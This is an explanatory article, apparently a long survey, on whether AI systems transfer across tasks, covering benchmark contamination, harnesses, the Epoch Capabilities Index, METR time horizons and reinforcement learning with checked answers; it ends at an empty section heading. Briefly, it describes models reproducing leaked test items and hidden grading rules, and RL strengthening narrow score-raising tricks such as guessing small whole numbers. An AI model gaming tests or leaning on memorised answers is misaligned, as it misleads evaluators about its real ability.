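# How far current AI systems transfer across tasks without task-specific engineering

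## What counts as transfer and what counts as task-specific engineering

Transfer means good performance on a task that nobody prepared the system for, either in its training or in the software around it. Task-specific engineering is the human work of making a system succeed at one task or one family of tasks by collecting training data, writing prompts, building tools and control software, or writing a whole program from scratch. Most successes involve some of both, and the proportions determine how much work the next task will take. If a system plays a new game well through ability it already had, the game after that should take almost no extra engineering, but if six engineers spent a month preparing it, the next game will take a similar effort.

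### How a current system is made

Current systems are built around a model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) across a very large body of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), it was pretrained on 300 billion tokens. After pretraining, a model can continue a piece of text, but it does not yet follow instructions reliably or carry out long tasks.

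After the initial training, developers fine-tune the model by adjusting its weights further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. RL takes many attempts, so developers build RL environments, which are task settings with automatic scoring. Coding and mathematics suit RL because a program can often check the answer.

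The harness is what surrounds the finished model. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes it as the prompts, tools, memory mechanisms and control logic that support the model's interaction with its environment. The model and harness together make an agent. In the airline booking example from *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the model plans the search, tool software sends requests to the airline's website, a perception component turns seat maps and prices into something the model can use, and a memory stores earlier searches. The prompt is the text given to the model at the time of use, and it does not change the model's weights. It contains instructions, the task and sometimes worked examples.

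The line between model and harness has moved over the years. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of the same name, the ARC Prize Foundation says that chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, began as something outside researchers built around GPT-3. OpenAI later built it into its model o1. A test score therefore reflects both the model and its harness. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) measure the complete system for this reason.

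### Memorised answers

Published definitions of transfer are often loose. Zhang and colleagues call an agent generalisable if it keeps performing well on scenarios absent from its fine-tuning data. An agent fine-tuned on Delta's website would qualify if it also performed well on Frontier's. But that agent may have been trained on plenty of text about Frontier during pretraining, and its harness may contain a browser tool written for airline sites. Strict transfer excludes both kinds of help. It is also harder to establish, because the developers of leading models seldom publish their training data, so testers have to rely on indirect signs.

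The first thing to rule out is contamination, which means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. *CoEval* (2026) fine-tuned a small model, with half a billion weights, to memorise 200 public science questions, and compared it with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o-mini. On the memorised questions, the small model scored 1.00 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.845. On 100 new questions testing the same ability, the small model scored 0.74, below GPT-4o-mini's 0.81.

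*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes benchmaxxing, where a developer tunes a model towards a benchmark using similar examples, from benchleaking, where the test items themselves enter training. The researchers tested four public base models (models after pretraining only) on questions from 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their official solutions, and in one case reproduced a typing error. Together, its outputs reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. When the researchers gave every leaked item zero credit, ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

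The adjusted figure does not estimate ERNIE's real ability, because the model could presumably have solved some of the leaked items unaided. The matching rule biases the figure the other way, toward overstating ability, because it detects only exact copies and misses items that leaked in paraphrase.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models on original test items and on paraphrases of the same items. A model with the skill should do equally well on both, while one that memorised the wording should do worse on the paraphrases. The rankings on the two sets correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. However, these are older models, from the generation of Llama-2 and Qwen1.5, and a stable ranking requires contamination to be spread about evenly, which it plainly was not among the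 four base models above. Even when contamination inflates every score equally and the ranking holds, the scores don't show whether a system can do the task, which is what matters for transfer.

Xiao and Cheng also found that the paraphrases on one of their four benchmarks were harder than the original tasks, so even clean models scored about 21 percentage points lower on them. A drop on altered tasks therefore proves memorisation only when compared with the results of a model known to be clean. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* included no clean model when it repeated a test in which researchers had slightly changed 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%, but some of that drop may have occurred because the changed tasks were harder.

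A better sign that a model has seen a benchmark's material is that it states things it could not have worked out. According to the automatic judge in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned rules from the hidden grading tests on 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, while its predecessor did so on 1 of 63. One of the published examples, about the vocal ranges of a four-part choir, is weaker evidence because textbook conventions exist for them. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a cleaner test, in which the model has to supply a wrong option that was removed from a multiple-choice question. Nobody can deduce the exact wording of a wrong answer, so a correct guess suggests memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed right far more often on established benchmarks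 than on newly written questions.

### Breadth, and learning on the spot

Even on test items that were not in its training data, a model can look general because its developers trained it so broadly that almost any task a user thinks of is close to something it has seen. The ARC Prize Foundation takes this view of today's reasoning models. It argues that they can automate a domain when the pretrained model knows enough about it and the domain provides an exact way to check answers. It also argues that they still depend on task-specific training, which now covers chains of reasoning rather than the task data itself. On this account, their breadth is the sum of many separate training efforts.

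That reading is contested, and the foundation has a stake in it because it makes tests meant to expose the gap. The reading does predict that a system whose breadth comes from coverage should do badly in domains where data are scarce and nobody has built a checker, while a system with transfer should still do well there. Even a high average across a hundred well-covered domains cannot show which kind of system it is.

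A system may also learn a task while doing it, from examples in the prompt or by trying things and observing the results. This counts as transfer because no engineer does any task-specific work, but the system did not start with the skill, and learning it takes time and involves mistakes. Some tests measure how efficiently a system learns. The games of ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, and the score falls with every action a system takes beyond what a person needs. Practice does not always help. Rodionov let agents solve seven tutorial mazes before a target maze, and those running on GPT-5.5 did worse than they did without the tutorials. Agents on the newer GPT-5.6-sol did better at one of two effort settings and showed no clear effect at the other.

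### Intelligence as efficiency

Much of this vocabulary goes back to François Chollet, who designed the first ARC puzzles and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. This measure weighs the skill a system attains across a stated scope of tasks against its priors (what its makers built in), its experience (the data and practice it received), and how far the tasks lie from that experience. If two systems reach the same skill on equally unfamiliar tasks, the one with fewer priors and less experience is more intelligent by this measure. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* summarizes the idea as how quickly one can learn new skills.

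The definition is needed because a developer can reach almost any level of performance on a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, and that performance does not show the system's own ability to generalise. Chollet therefore asks for developer-aware generalisation, meaning success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. A puzzle that is new to the system does not qualify if its developer foresaw it. The strict definition of transfer is close to developer-aware generalisation.

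An obvious objection to Chollet's definition is that users want results, and a company that needs its invoices read does not care whether the system learned from ten examples or ten million. Chollet accepts this when doing the specified task is the whole purpose, and he does not present his definition as the only correct meaning of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, though it accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet's formula is also hard to apply because it requires figures for the system's priors and experience, which nobody outside the company can supply for a commercial model trained on undisclosed data.

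The users' objection holds for a fixed task but not for a forecast. To predict what the system will do in a new domain, or how long a competitor would need to extend it to that domain, forecasters have to know how the system acquired its present skill. The ARC Prize Foundation concedes that better harnesses have economic value whether or not they bring general intelligence closer.

### Six levels of engineering

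Task-specific engineering comes in degrees. Ordered roughly from least human work to most:

1. A task description alone. For its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard the ARC Prize Foundation tells the model in a few short sentences that it is playing a game, that the goal is to win, and how to format a reply. It supplies no tools. A success here is the best evidence of transfer there is, on condition that the training held nothing similar.
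2. A general harness, which stays the same across unrelated tasks. Rodionov ran one agent with identical code, prompts and tools on visual games, mazes and command-line work. A success shows that the model can organise its own effort when it has ordinary equipment such as files and a command line. Somebody engineered that equipment, but every task shares the cost.
3. Prompts or examples written for the task. This may take a knowledgeable person an hour or several days. A success shows either that the ability was there and needed drawing out, which researchers call elicitation, or that the prompt contained part of the solution. Usually one can tell by reading the prompt.
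4. A harness built for the task family, with its own controllers, fixed procedures and ways of presenting information. A success shows that the model can carry out a strategy an engineer devised. It may not reach far: in early trials on ARC-AGI-3 one such harness took a model from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.
5. Training on the task family, by fine-tuning or by RL in environments that resemble the test. The team that won the 2025 ARC Prize competition did this with a small model of 4 billion weights, artificial puzzles and further training during the test itself, and scored 24%. A success shows that this kind of model can learn this kind of task. Whether anything carries over to other kinds is a separate question.
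6. A purpose-built system. The chess program Stockfish scores positions by features that people selected, king safety and pawn structure among them, and searches ahead with rules specific to chess. A success shows that people understood the task well enough to write it down.

The levels are ordered roughly by how much human work went into the specific task. A laboratory with good automatic checkers may need less work to train on a task family than to design a harness for it, and many systems combine several levels. The larger problem is that the label has to describe the system's whole history, which often only the developer knows. A tester who sends a bare task description to a commercial model sees what looks like the first level, but the developer may have spent months training the model on exactly that family of tasks.

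### Four cases

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it no knowledge of the games beyond the rules. They used the same algorithm and settings for all three games, except that they scaled the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

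But they trained a separate network from scratch for each game, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the practice games. People also shaped the input and output layers by hand for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. The method therefore carried over between games, but the networks show no transfer. Chollet likewise distinguishes a training algorithm from the network it produces, and Zhang and colleagues' terms "generalisable framework" and "generalisable agent" fit this distinction. Moving from chess to shogi took little human labour, far less than writing another Stockfish, because board games have exact rules. These rules let a computer generate and score unlimited practice, which is possible for few jobs outside games.

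In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3 once and then tested it on dozens of language tasks without changing its weights. Earlier practice had been to fine-tune a model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. They instead gave GPT-3 a plain instruction alone, an instruction with one example, or as many examples as fitted into the prompt, typically 10 to 100. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was 64.3% with the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last figure matched or beat fine-tuned systems that also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 still struggled on some other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

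The engineering for each task had thus shrunk to a page of text. It is harder to say whether GPT-3 was transferring, and Brown and colleagues left the question open. They could not tell whether the model learned a task from the examples or recognised one it had met in pretraining, and they suspected that this varied by task. The model must have learned translation in pretraining, but unscrambling words or using an invented word after one definition looked more like learning from the prompt. They also checked for contamination and found that it had little effect on most of the test sets. They marked or left out the few exceptions.

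The ARC Prize Foundation describes a third kind of system, a model trained on puzzles that resemble the test. The model generates new puzzles in the style of the benchmark and solves them, a program verifies the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of rounds, so many training puzzles closely resemble the test puzzles that the model needs to adapt very little. No test item has leaked, so a search for memorised answers would find nothing, and the model does reason its way to each solution. But it has still been trained on the task family, so a high score does not demonstrate transfer.

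The foundation believes that this happened with its first two benchmarks, by accident or by design. Its published evidence is a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This shows that the model had learned ARC puzzles well, but not that anyone ran the loop, because ordinary pretraining would have picked up the public puzzles, which had been on the web since 2019.

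The last case is a model that writes its own harness. Lehmann and Vahdati argue that when an engineer studies a system's failures and redesigns its software for each new task, the improvement is in the engineer's understanding, which the engineer then builds into the system by hand. If the model redesigns the software itself, the adaptation belongs to the system. Identical code therefore counts as a harness built for the task family if a person wrote it, and as learning during the task if the agent did.

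The distinction between transfer and task-specific engineering matters because it determines who has to redo the work for the next task. Drawing it also requires a full account of what people still supplied. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, each model wrote a program for playing ARC-AGI-3 games and revised it twice, with only a small and uncertain average gain on held-out games. No human edited the code, but people provided a general coding tool, a workspace with documentation on how to interact with the games, and scored feedback from five practice games they had picked.

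## Whether ability in one domain predicts ability in another

Outsiders can rarely see how a developer trained a commercial model, but they can see its scores on dozens of benchmarks. Models that score well in one domain also tend to score well in others, so a good result at coding is a reason to expect a good result at law or chemistry. This pattern may reflect a single general ability, but the evidence that transfer explains it is much weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself.

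### Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others

Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranked models on more than a dozen benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank in maths nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

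In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. Researchers look for such a factor by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance between test-takers. In human test batteries, this first factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance. For AI models the figure is often higher. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac that found 66%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

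These percentages depend heavily on which tests are included. Krakauer's five benchmarks all consist of questions or short programming problems. When *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) analysed 23 tasks from cybersecurity alone, the first factor accounted for 95%, though with only ten models. Epoch AI included office work, video and a factory-building game, and its first factor accounted for about half. The number of factors also varies between studies. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one early analysis found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found one. Nearly every study finds a large first factor, but its exact size depends partly on the choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* reaches that conclusion from its own result, arguing that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

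### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number for this shared factor. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula is:

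expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))), which is the chance of success on a single question or the expected share of the marks on a whole benchmark. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. One unit above the difficulty, e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the score is 1/1.37, or 73%. Two units above, it is 88%. The second unit of ability raises the score less than the first because the curve flattens as the score approaches 100%.

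Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores alone, using a program that finds the values that together best reproduce every score in the table. If models that do well elsewhere fail on a benchmark, the fit assigns that benchmark a high difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link the tests they did take.

Epoch AI measures ability on a scale with arbitrary units, set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A large gain on one benchmark need not mean a large gain in ability, because the size of the gain also depends on the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, a model that moves from 140 to 150 should go from 39%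 to 59%. On the first ARC-AGI benchmark, which has a slope of 0.21, the same model should go from 25% to 72%.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing comes from the modelling assumptions. The same is true of IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in cleverness as going from 115 to 130. The objection seems right. It hardly affects the ranking of models, but it weakens claims about how much faster ability is growing than before.

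One number per model reproduces the benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that the predicted scores accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in actual scores (R² = 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The scores reflect complete systems, because much of the data comes from outside leaderboards where different models ran in different harnesses, and Epoch takes each model's best result on each benchmark.

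### The second factor

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the benchmarks that matter most to the first factor all have positive and fairly even weights, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. To decide how many further factors to take seriously, Epoch compared their sizes with those of factors from random data of the same shape. The second factor was borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise.

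The second factor gives high positive weights to simulated office work, operating a computer and the factory game, and negative weights to video, predicting simple physics from pictures and the hardest maths. The five highest-ranking models on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than the index predicted at fixing bugs in real software projects and worse at working out where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

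Epoch AI can estimate a model's ability in one domain by using only that domain's benchmarks and keeping their difficulties and slopes fixed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models still score higher in software engineering than overall on this measure. The gap in maths may be closing, since the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general scores.

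Anthropic has put much of its effort into coding agents. If that training had improved advanced maths as much as agentic coding, the early gap should not have appeared, so the gap is some evidence against complete transfer. The recent narrowing is harder to interpret, because the scores would look the same whether Anthropic trained more on maths or the coding skill began to carry over.

### Why correlated scores do not prove transfer

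Benchmark scores can correlate across models even when training on one skill never helps with another. Suppose ten benchmarks each test a different skill, and no skill transfers to any other. One developer trains its model on all ten and scores 90% on each, while a second trains on none of them and scores 20% on each. Across these two models, every benchmark correlates perfectly with every other, and one factor explains all of the variance. The same holds with more developers as long as each spreads its effort evenly, because a developer with a larger budget can train more on every skill.

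Testing an eleventh skill that nobody had trained for would show whether ability transfers. If it doesn't, the company with the large budget would do no better on that skill than its rivals.

Epoch AI calls this kind of world "contingent". In the contrasting "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. The history of AI offers examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, whereas early language models, trained to predict fairly unfiltered web text, overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent view for current models. It considers the second factor weak evidence and thinks developers' spending on RL environments for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though that spending would also make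 sense if training in those environments transferred very well.

Some evidence also supports the deep reading. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A shared ability would explain why one change in training method was followed by faster average progress across dozens of benchmarks. But an average can also go up when scores rise sharply on some benchmarks and barely move on others, and developers were choosing what to train on throughout this period.

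Krakauer borrows a distinction from the debate over human intelligence between psychometric g, a statistical regularity in test scores, and psychological g, a real capacity that would cause that regularity. Many psychologists accept the first but deny the second. There is more reason to be cautious about inferring such a capacity in AI models, because they are not independent draws from a population. Companies design each model to beat the last, train models on overlapping text from the internet, and tune them towards known benchmarks.

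Release date alone produces much of the correlation. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, and its data on time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. A sample that contains both will show high correlations whatever the reason for the progress. Krakauer repeated the analysis by period on four benchmarks. The first factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer interprets the decline as growing specialisation under a general factor, but concedes that four models are too few to confirm this. Leading models had also come close to the maximum score on some of these tests by then, where small differences are mostly noise, and this could also explain the decline.

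Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied results from a large public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor in the scores was largely a stand-in for model size (the number of weights). Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities, which produce the scores with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model predicted scores on held-out tasks better than a rival method that takes abilities directly from the benchmark scores. Transfer could still play a role, because a larger network may do better at everything either by learning more general skills or by having room for more separate ones.

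A weak correlation between models' scores in different domains would not disprove transfer. If all the leading models had almost the same general ability, their scores would differ mainly because of specialized strengths and chance. The scores would then correlate poorly across domains, even if general ability accounted for most of each model's performance.

The two worlds should look different in domains that developers have ignored, so Epoch proposes testing models on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual to see whether scores follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for it. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention, which would bias the collection of benchmarks. The more direct method is to train a model on one set of tasks, hold everything else fixed,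 and measure how its performance on other tasks changes.

### Fitting a time horizon

An ECI score shows how a model compares with other models, but not with people. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, uses human working time as its scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

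METR first needs a human time for every task. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable measurement, it uses an expert's estimate. It then tries out the new model on a small development set, where it chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures, before running the agent six times on each task of a larger test set. Finally it fits a curve to the successes and failures:

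chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI curve with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. Each doubling in task length adds one unit of difficulty. In METR's original set of tasks, β averaged about 0.6. With that slope, an agent whose horizon is two hours should succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 77% of half-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

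The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When an agent succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on each task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and found that it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

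Ho and colleagues found that their general index predicts these horizons well. They fitted a straight line between the index and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models, and it had an R² of 0.85 on the rest. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. This is useful evidence that the common factor extends beyond question-answering to long software tasks. But METR's horizons are now among the inputs to the ECI, so the two measures now agree partly because one is used to calculate the other.

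### Horizons in other domains

METR's tasks come mainly from software and research. Its wider comparison, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), used scores from nine existing benchmarks instead of new experiments. The benchmarks included competitive programming, contest maths, graduate science questions, questions about videos and two tests of computer use: OSWorld, in which agents work from images of the screen, and WebArena, in which they use websites. METR also included Tesla's driver-assistance software, counting an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task.

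The data were rougher than in METR's own tests. For many benchmarks, METR had only the published overall percentage, which is not enough to fit both a horizon and a slope, so it assumed the usual slope of 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce that score. Some human times came from the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, who timed himself on 28 practice problems for the MATH benchmark and, for competitive programming, used his approximate times from preparing for job interviews.

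The best models of early to mid-2025 had time horizons mostly between 50 and 200 minutes in software, maths and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled roughly every 20 months. METR gave no horizon for videos because success hardly depended on the length of the video. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the domains.

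Computer use was the exception, with short time horizons. In *OSWorld*'s own sample of 550 failures, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had planned the right steps. *Cross-domain time horizon*, a preliminary version of the comparison, suggested that models could absorb a lot of information but could not act coherently. A reader replied that poor vision and mouse control were likelier causes. If the reader was right, the models could already plan the work, and better perception should improve most kinds of screen tasks. A failure of coherence would be more serious because it would also affect long tasks away from the screen. Poor mouse control does not obviously explain the short horizons on WebArena, where agents can read the structure of a web page and need not rely on images.

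The 40-to-100-fold gap was measured on 2025 models and may have changed by late 2026. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) put the best OSWorld score in spring 2025 at a little over 40%, compared with about 73% for people, who took a median of 112 seconds per task. Ho expected scores above 85% by the end of that year. METR was still citing the 40-to-100-fold gap in January 2026. Epoch AI's index has since added a successor, OSWorld 2.0, alongside the original. If time horizons for computer use were two minutes in March 2025 and kept doubling every four months, they would be approaching an hour by October 2026. The original OSWorld could hardly test this projection because its tasks are far too short.

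### Similar rates and similar levels

People often confuse two claims about these results: that AI is improving at similar rates across domains, and that it has reached a similar level in each. If one domain has a horizon of 100 minutes, another has a horizon of two minutes, and both horizons double every four months, then after two years they are about 107 hours and about two hours. The second is still 50 times shorter, but at this rate that gap is a lag of a little under two years, which is how long the second domain took to reach the first one's starting level.

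High correlations between benchmarks establish neither claim. If every model's horizon in computer use were one fiftieth of its horizon in software, the two domains would rank the models identically. The rankings would also match if horizons doubled every three months in one domain and every 20 months in the other. The index has the same limitation. Its formula needs the difficulty of a new domain's tests to predict a score there, and Epoch can learn this only by testing models on them. Ability in other domains therefore helps predict which model will do best in a new domain, but not how well that model will do.

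Epoch AI's scores for separate domains cannot show whether AI systems improve at the same rate in each domain. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales the maths and software scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so their similar rise on a chart is a result of the scaling.

The evidence that ability levels differ between domains is strong. In January 2026 METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with its estimate of about two hours for software tasks. Coding ability has improved since. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which agents can spend weeks rebuilding real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long, and the best model scores 56%. Ho argues that someone who measured horizons only on chess in the early 1990s would have credited computers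 with hours or days, even though computers could do almost no other skilled work at the time.

The evidence that AI improves at similar rates across domains is weaker. METR's doubling times for time horizons range from about three months for contest maths to about 20 months for Tesla's driving, which means 16-fold growth in a year compared with 1.5-fold. Waymo is probably well ahead of Tesla, so the slow figure may reflect Tesla rather than driving in general. The other benchmarks are biased towards fast progress, because researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and developers can use RL to train on tasks that a program can grade easily. METR adds that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that hardly appear in any of its data. Its comparison also includes too few domains with short time horizons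 to show whether those domains catch up.

### Higher reliability and the top of the scale

A 50% chance of success is too low for much practical work, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the fitted curve predicts an 80% chance of success. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.6, it is about a fifth as long, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. In METR's first results, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Ho extended the same curve to 99% and got a horizon of less than a minute, but noted METR's warning that the data do not support estimates at such extremes.

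The 80% figure depends partly on performance on harder tasks, because METR fits only two numbers to each agent, the horizon and the slope, and uses one curve for easy and hard tasks alike. If a new model does better on very long tasks where earlier models failed, the curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can be lower than theirs even though it is no worse at short tasks. Estimating a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score at most 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates so far, but that does not show how far apart they are.

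METR is running out of long tasks. Its January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. The estimates also depend on the mix of tasks. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes under the previous version to 214 under the new one, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Shifts like these shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March, METR also corrected an error in its fitting procedure.

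When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR estimates the task length at which an agent fails half the time, so it needs tasks that the agent fails. The strongest models now fail few of METR's tasks, so their estimates depend on a small number of very long ones. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates.

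## Whether training on some tasks improves others

Researchers train a model on some tasks and compare its scores on others before and after, because correlations between benchmarks cannot show whether skill carries over. Most use reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which is now central to how the leading laboratories train their models. In the small models tested, scores rise a great deal on the trained tasks, while scores on other tasks usually rise a little and sometimes fall.

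### How checked answers change a model

In mathematics a program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and in coding it runs tests on the code the model wrote. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, often between 8 and 64. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The program gives each attempt a score of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
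3. The training procedure compares each attempt with the rest of its group. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the experiments below, an attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The procedure adjusts the weights so that every token of an above-average attempt becomes more likely and every token of a below-average attempt becomes less likely. A cap limits how much a single update can change.

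Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight attempts are correct or all are wrong, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

Step 4 strengthens everything in a successful attempt, whether or not it helped. For example, a model may solve an equation, put the answer back in, notice an error and correct it. Checking like this raises the success rate on many kinds of problem, so training on thousands of varied problems will strengthen it, and the model may go on to check its code or its chemistry as well. But if the training problems all have small whole numbers as answers, guessing small whole numbers also raises the score, so training will strengthen that habit too. The procedure itself doesn't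 favour general strategies, so they prevail only when the training tasks are varied enough that narrow tricks no longer raise the score.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, believes that models learn general strategies when they are trained on a range of checkable tasks. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), he wrote that these models learn by themselves to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they work things out.

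The main alternative to RL is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on solutions that a person or a stronger model wrote. This makes each token of those solutions more likely, so the model learns to imitate text it often would not have produced itself.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation

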